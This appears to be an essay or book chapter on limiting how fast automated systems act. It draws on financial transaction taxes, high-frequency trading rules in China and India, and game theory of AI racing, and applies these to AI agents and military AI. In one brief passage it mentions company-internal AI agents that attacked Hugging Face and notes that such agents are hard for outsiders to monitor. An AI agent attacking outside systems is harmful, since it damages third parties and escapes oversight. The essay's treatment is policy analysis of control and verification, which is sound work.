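The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Recent evidence on taxing financial transactions* (2013) compared French shares with similar Dutch ones and found that trading fell by about 10% on the main exchange and about 40% away from it. Investors therefore did not respond to the tax by moving their trades off the exchange. Colliard and Hoffmann found that shares passed from investors who trade often to investors who hold them for longer. These two sources are not independent, since the ECB employed Hoffmann and drew on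 an early version of his work. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* finds that traders reacted before the tax began and that the evidence for a lasting fall in trading is weak.

France also taxes high-frequency orders directly, but the tax has failed. Naegelen (2023) describes it in *visant à élargir l'assiette de la taxe sur les transactions financières*, a report to the French parliament. It applies to firms operating in France that send orders for a security less than half a second apart and then cancel or change more than 80% of them in a day. They pay 0.01% of the amount above that threshold, so a firm that placed €10 million of orders and cancelled €9 million would owe €100. Naegelen reports that the tax raises nothing, while an amendment in the Assemblée nationale cites an official estimate of less than €100,000.

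Naegelen repeats an economist's judgement that the tax only moved high-frequency trading to other countries. That is plausible, but the missing revenue does not prove it. The tax exempts market makers, who do most of this trading, and a firm that cancels 75% of its orders owes nothing even if it stays in Paris.

Sweden provides clearer evidence of trading moving abroad. From 1984 it taxed share trades carried out by Swedish intermediaries, at 0.5% and later 1%. By the end of the decade, over half of the trading in large Swedish companies had moved to London, according to research cited in *The Financial Transaction Tax* (Capelle-Blancard, 2017). Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. Britain charges 0.5% on purchases of shares in British companies wherever the buyer is, so a buyer in New York cannot avoid the tax by using an American broker. Foreigners apparently pay more than half of it. Capelle-Blancard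 argues for such taxes, but the contrast between the two countries does not depend on his view.

| Measure | What it counts | Whom it reaches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's message fee, 2012 | orders, changes, cancellations and trades | everyone trading on Canadian markets | 30% fewer messages, wider spreads |
| Sweden's share tax, 1984–1991 | share trades | Swedish intermediaries | over half of trading in large companies moved to London |
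| Britain's stamp duty, since 1694 | share purchases | buyers of British companies' shares, wherever they are | still in force |
| France's share tax, since 2012 | purchases still held at the end of the day | buyers of large French companies' shares, wherever they are | about 10% less trading at first |
| France's tax on cancelled orders | cancellations and changes above 80% | firms operating in France | almost no revenue |

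The share taxes may have lasted partly because they spare the fastest traders. Capelle-Blancard estimates that they do not apply to 80% to 90% of share trading in France and Britain. In 2017 the French parliament voted to extend its tax to shares bought and sold within the same day, but repealed the extension before it took effect because of technical difficulties, fears for Paris as a financial centre and hopes of a European tax. AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* reports that France has raised its share tax twice since 2012, most recently to 0.4% in April 2025.

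### Thresholds in China and India, and Taiwan's move the other way

China went further in July 2025, when its three stock exchanges began classing an account as high-frequency if it sends and cancels more than 300 orders in a second or more than 20,000 in a day, according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025). Accounts may legally exceed these thresholds but then have extra reporting duties, and the exchanges may act against accounts that trade abnormally.

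The daily threshold is much stricter than it looks. An account trading at 300 orders a second would reach it in 67 seconds. The average message-intensive trader in Canada would have exceeded it twelvefold. The small programs that Anthropic's agents wrote sent 30 requests a second and would have reached it in about 11 minutes.

China's securities regulator has also planned fees on orders and cancellations. According to Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024), the fees are meant to slow trading by raising its costs, an effect that Canada's fee had by accident. The exchanges had not yet published a scale of charges when Simmons & Simmons described the rules in *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*. Conventus Law notes that high-frequency traders in China's futures markets must also report where their servers are.

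Foreign investors cannot avoid the rules by trading from outside the country. Many of them buy mainland shares through Stock Connect, a link with the Hong Kong exchange, where their reporting duties are generally in line with domestic ones, according to Conventus Law. An economist at a Chinese fund company told Global Times that the rules would reduce volatility. Testing that prediction would require separating the rules' effects from everything else that moved Chinese share prices after July 2025.

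India sets a much lower threshold for small investors. Under rules from 2025, individuals who trade with a program must register it with the exchange if it sends more than 10 orders a second. Slower programs face lighter requirements, so India, like China, uses speed mainly to decide which traders to monitor.

Taiwan, by contrast, sped up its market by switching to continuous trading in March 2020. Until then, its stock exchange had collected orders and matched them every five seconds, much like the batch auctions described earlier but with an interval 50 times as long. The exchange said the change would make trading more efficient, give investors more current information and bring Taiwan into line with other major markets. No other exchange in Taiwan traded the same shares, so it was not losing business to a faster domestic competitor. A slow market can therefore come under pressure to speed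 up simply because international investors expect continuous trading.

### When acting alone is expensive

A government thinking of a limit has to weigh the harm it would prevent against the business it would lose. Let *B* be what a fast activity is worth to the country each year, *H* the harm it does there, and *m* the share of it that would move abroad. If the part that moves keeps doing the same harm from outside, the limit is worthwhile when

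$$(1-m) \times H > m \times B$$

With *B* at 100 and *H* at 40, the country gains as long as less than about 29% of the activity leaves, or less than 40% if the activity takes its harm with it. Sweden lost more than half of the trading in its large companies, so on these invented values its tax would have failed. France lost about 10%, and much of that trading stopped rather than moved. The calculation is biased in favor of limits because it assumes that whatever stays is worth as much as before, whereas in Canada prices got worse for those who stayed.

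Lost business is only part of the harm when slowed and unslowed systems compete directly and the first to act wins. A limit on only one country's firms makes them lose to faster rivals wherever they meet, whereas a limit on everyone in a market makes home and foreign traders wait equally, so neither falls behind.

A country loses little by setting a speed limit if it controls access to something that others need, as China and Britain do with their companies' shares, or if the limit mainly prevents losses at home. For example, a hospital that makes its agents wait before changing a patient's medication does not lose patients to faster hospitals abroad, and an electricity company that caps how often its agents may adjust the grid does not lose customers to faster companies abroad.

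### Agents that cross borders

Suppose a country wants AI agents to wait a minute before closing a sale, so that the seller can check the offer. If the rule covers the country's own firms, their agents will compete abroad against agents that answer at once. The slower agents will lose most sales if buyers' agents favour the first offer as strongly as they did in the Microsoft simulation. If the rule instead covers every agent that sells to the country's residents, all sellers have to wait, so none loses sales to a faster rival.

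According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Act already covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as well as systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act sets no speed limit, but lawmakers could add one with the same reach, and few large companies would give up European customers to avoid a one-minute delay on each sale.

Enforcement would be harder. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share the task, and according to the paper, agents make it less clear who is responsible, which could delay action. Governments may also lack the money and expertise they need, according to the same paper. An agent can have a developer in one country, an owner in a second and a server in a third, so a regulator may need days to find out whom to contact about an event that took seconds.

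Restricting market access also cannot enforce a speed limit on people who don't need that access. A criminal whose agent breaks into a European bank is not selling anything in Europe and will ignore the limit. A limit on ordinary agents therefore needs to exempt security software, as a general pause would.

### What a common limit would need

Countries find it hard to agree on even a simple common rule. The European Commission proposed a transaction tax in 2011, and eleven countries committed to one the following year. They planned to start by 2016 but never did. The tax would have been difficult to escape, because it would have applied if the shares were issued in a participating country or if either party to the trade lived in one. Naegelen, who wanted a broader tax, blames much of the deadlock on France, which tried to persuade the others to adopt its own narrow version. Countries with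 different national rules may find it harder to agree on a common one, because each already has its own rule to defend.

Countries would first have to agree on how to measure speed. France uses the time between orders and the share cancelled, China and India count orders per second, and Canada charges for each message. A system can be slow by one measure and fast by another. Counting only an AI agent's own steps, for example, would miss the much faster programs it can write. A limit for agents should therefore count the requests that reach other people's systems, totalled across all of one owner's agents. China's limit of 300 orders per second applies to each account, so a trader could try to stay below it by using many accounts, although the exchanges can also classify accounts as high-frequency on other grounds.

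To enforce a speed limit, someone has to count how often agents interact. A stock exchange is the best place to do this because it sees every order and cancellation. A payment network sees only payments, and two agents might exchange thousands of messages before either pays. A cloud provider, which rents out the computers that many agents run on, can see how much computing and network traffic a customer uses. But it may be unable to read encrypted messages or tell which requests come from agents, and customers can spread their agents over several providers or buy their own machines.

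Counting orders per second takes one reliable clock, but checking that a system waited before responding to an event elsewhere takes two clocks that agree. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, so two compliant firms' clocks can differ by 200 microseconds. That is at least 20 times the 5 to 10 microseconds that typically decide a latency race in London, but only 0.02% of a compulsory one-second wait. Waits long enough for a person to think are therefore much easier to check than waits meant only to stop such races.

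To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the gain from cheating. In the two-firm table, a firm that secretly runs fast against a slow rival earns an extra 2 a year. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year, the fine must exceed 20, twice an honest firm's annual earnings. An exchange that detects nearly every breach could deter cheating with a fine only slightly above 2.

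No court can fine a powerful country, so the penalty is usually that the other side speeds up too. The table's figures show how much slow detection weakens this threat. Suppose cheating earns 2 a year until the rival notices it after *k* years, and costs 3 a year from then on. Let *δ* be the chance each year that the rivalry lasts another year. Honesty pays if

$$\delta^{k} > 0.4$$

If a violation is detected after one year, the agreement can hold only if the rivalry has more than a 40% chance of lasting each further year, as before. That chance must exceed 74% if detection takes three years, and 83% if it takes five. Inspection that detects violations sooner can therefore hold an agreement together even if the punishment stays the same.

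### Systems that outsiders cannot time

Regulators can measure the speed of some private systems without seeing inside them. If an agent sells to the public, an inspector can pose as a customer, send it a thousand requests and time the answers. This works less well for a company's internal agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, because outsiders see them only when something goes wrong. Even after the attack, investigators could examine those agents only with OpenAI's cooperation.

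Military systems are harder still to monitor. In his United Nations University essay, Marwala argues that governments should monitor how fast AI responds as well as what it does. He points out that central cloud systems can be audited in detail, whereas AI on drones or ships is scattered across many units. Once a missile with its own AI is in flight, nobody can correct it. He proposes that such systems keep records like an aircraft's black box. Those records could show how fast a weapon has acted, but they could not establish how fast it will act in the future.

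A common speed limit would be hard to maintain, mainly because a commander could remove a one-minute delay from a thousand drones with a single software update. Limits on missile launchers are easier to verify because inspectors can count launchers in satellite images, and a country needs months or years to build more. The temptation to remove the delay would be greatest at the start of a war, when both sides most need the limit to hold. A government would have to show its rival the weapon's code to prove that no such update exists, and the rival could search that code for weaknesses.

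Physical delays are easier to verify. If a country stores its nuclear warheads away from its missiles, it needs time to bring them together, and outsiders have some chance of seeing the trucks that carry them. That approach suits weapons whose use can be delayed for hours, but not short-range missile defence.

Governments could learn something by testing agents together, without revealing how the agents work. The SIPRI essay notes that no framework requires or helps AI companies to test how their agents behave with those of other companies. It suggests neutral test environments, coordinated with help from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the network of national AI safety institutes. Companies have some reason to take part, since their customers' agents will meet anyway, but armies have much less because a realistic test would show an opponent how their systems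 fight.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for a common limit, since it keeps one decision at human speed. But it is only a statement, and it doesn't define control or provide for inspections or penalties. It also leaves out the warning systems and advisory software that might shape a leader's decision within a few minutes.

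The two countries could agree to this statement without inspections because neither had to give up much. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike loses little by waiting, so it has good reason to keep people in control whether or not its rival does. This does not apply to air defence or cyberattacks, where a slower side may lose at once, so the statement is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on limits there.

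Talks have since resumed on a wider range of subjects. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.

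Neither government seems to have announced a limit on how fast its systems may act. The incident channel could still help with slower kinds of escalation. In the earlier example of two warning systems that trigger each other, officials would have time to call if each step took hours, but if each step took seconds, the loop would probably finish before they could set up a call with an interpreter.

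### Is restraint always a prisoner's dilemma?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that the race to develop AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two firms. People who doubt that rivals will ever slow down often describe the situation this way. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper is about how fast countries develop AI, not how fast AI systems act, but its argument about incentives applies to both.

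They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice in every case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is riskier than this suggests. A hurried country has less time to make its systems safe, and a rival that fears permanent domination might attack before the race is over. They also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. To see what such risks do to the choice, subtract a cost from a country's payoff whenever it races:

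| Own choice | Rival's choice | No cost of racing | Cost of 1.5 | Cost of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold back | holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| race | holds back | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| hold back | races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| race | races | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With no penalty for racing, this is the prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty of 1.5, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race, and both do best if neither races. With a penalty of 2.5, it should hold back even if its rival races. The penalties are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the original payoffs matters. Their position is closest to the case with a penalty of 1.5, because they accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and argue that cooperation and deterrence can influence the rival's choice.

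Whether they are right depends on facts that nobody can yet measure, above all how dangerous racing is and how much the winner would gain. A government that thinks the danger is small will still see a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint plainly does not always pose one. The latency races in London come close to a prisoner's dilemma, while the decision to launch nuclear weapons looks more like the last column.

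A country that falls behind because it limits how fast systems act can usually catch up, which is an advantage over limits on development. Supporters of racing to AGI fear that the loser could never catch up, but most fast interactions are repeated. London's traders compete hundreds of times a day over each large company's shares, and a country that found its speed limit too costly could drop it and lose little more than the business it had missed in the months the limit applied. War is the main exception, since a country may not get a second chance.

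In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI. A company that slowed down alone would face much the same difficulty as a country that slowed its agents alone, because rivals could overtake it and it could not easily check what they were doing in their data centres.

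Inspection matters most in the middle column. With those payoffs, a country does better by racing only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. An imperfect inspection could bring that estimate below half, even if it could never prove that the rival was holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would achieve nothing unless it came with a penalty.
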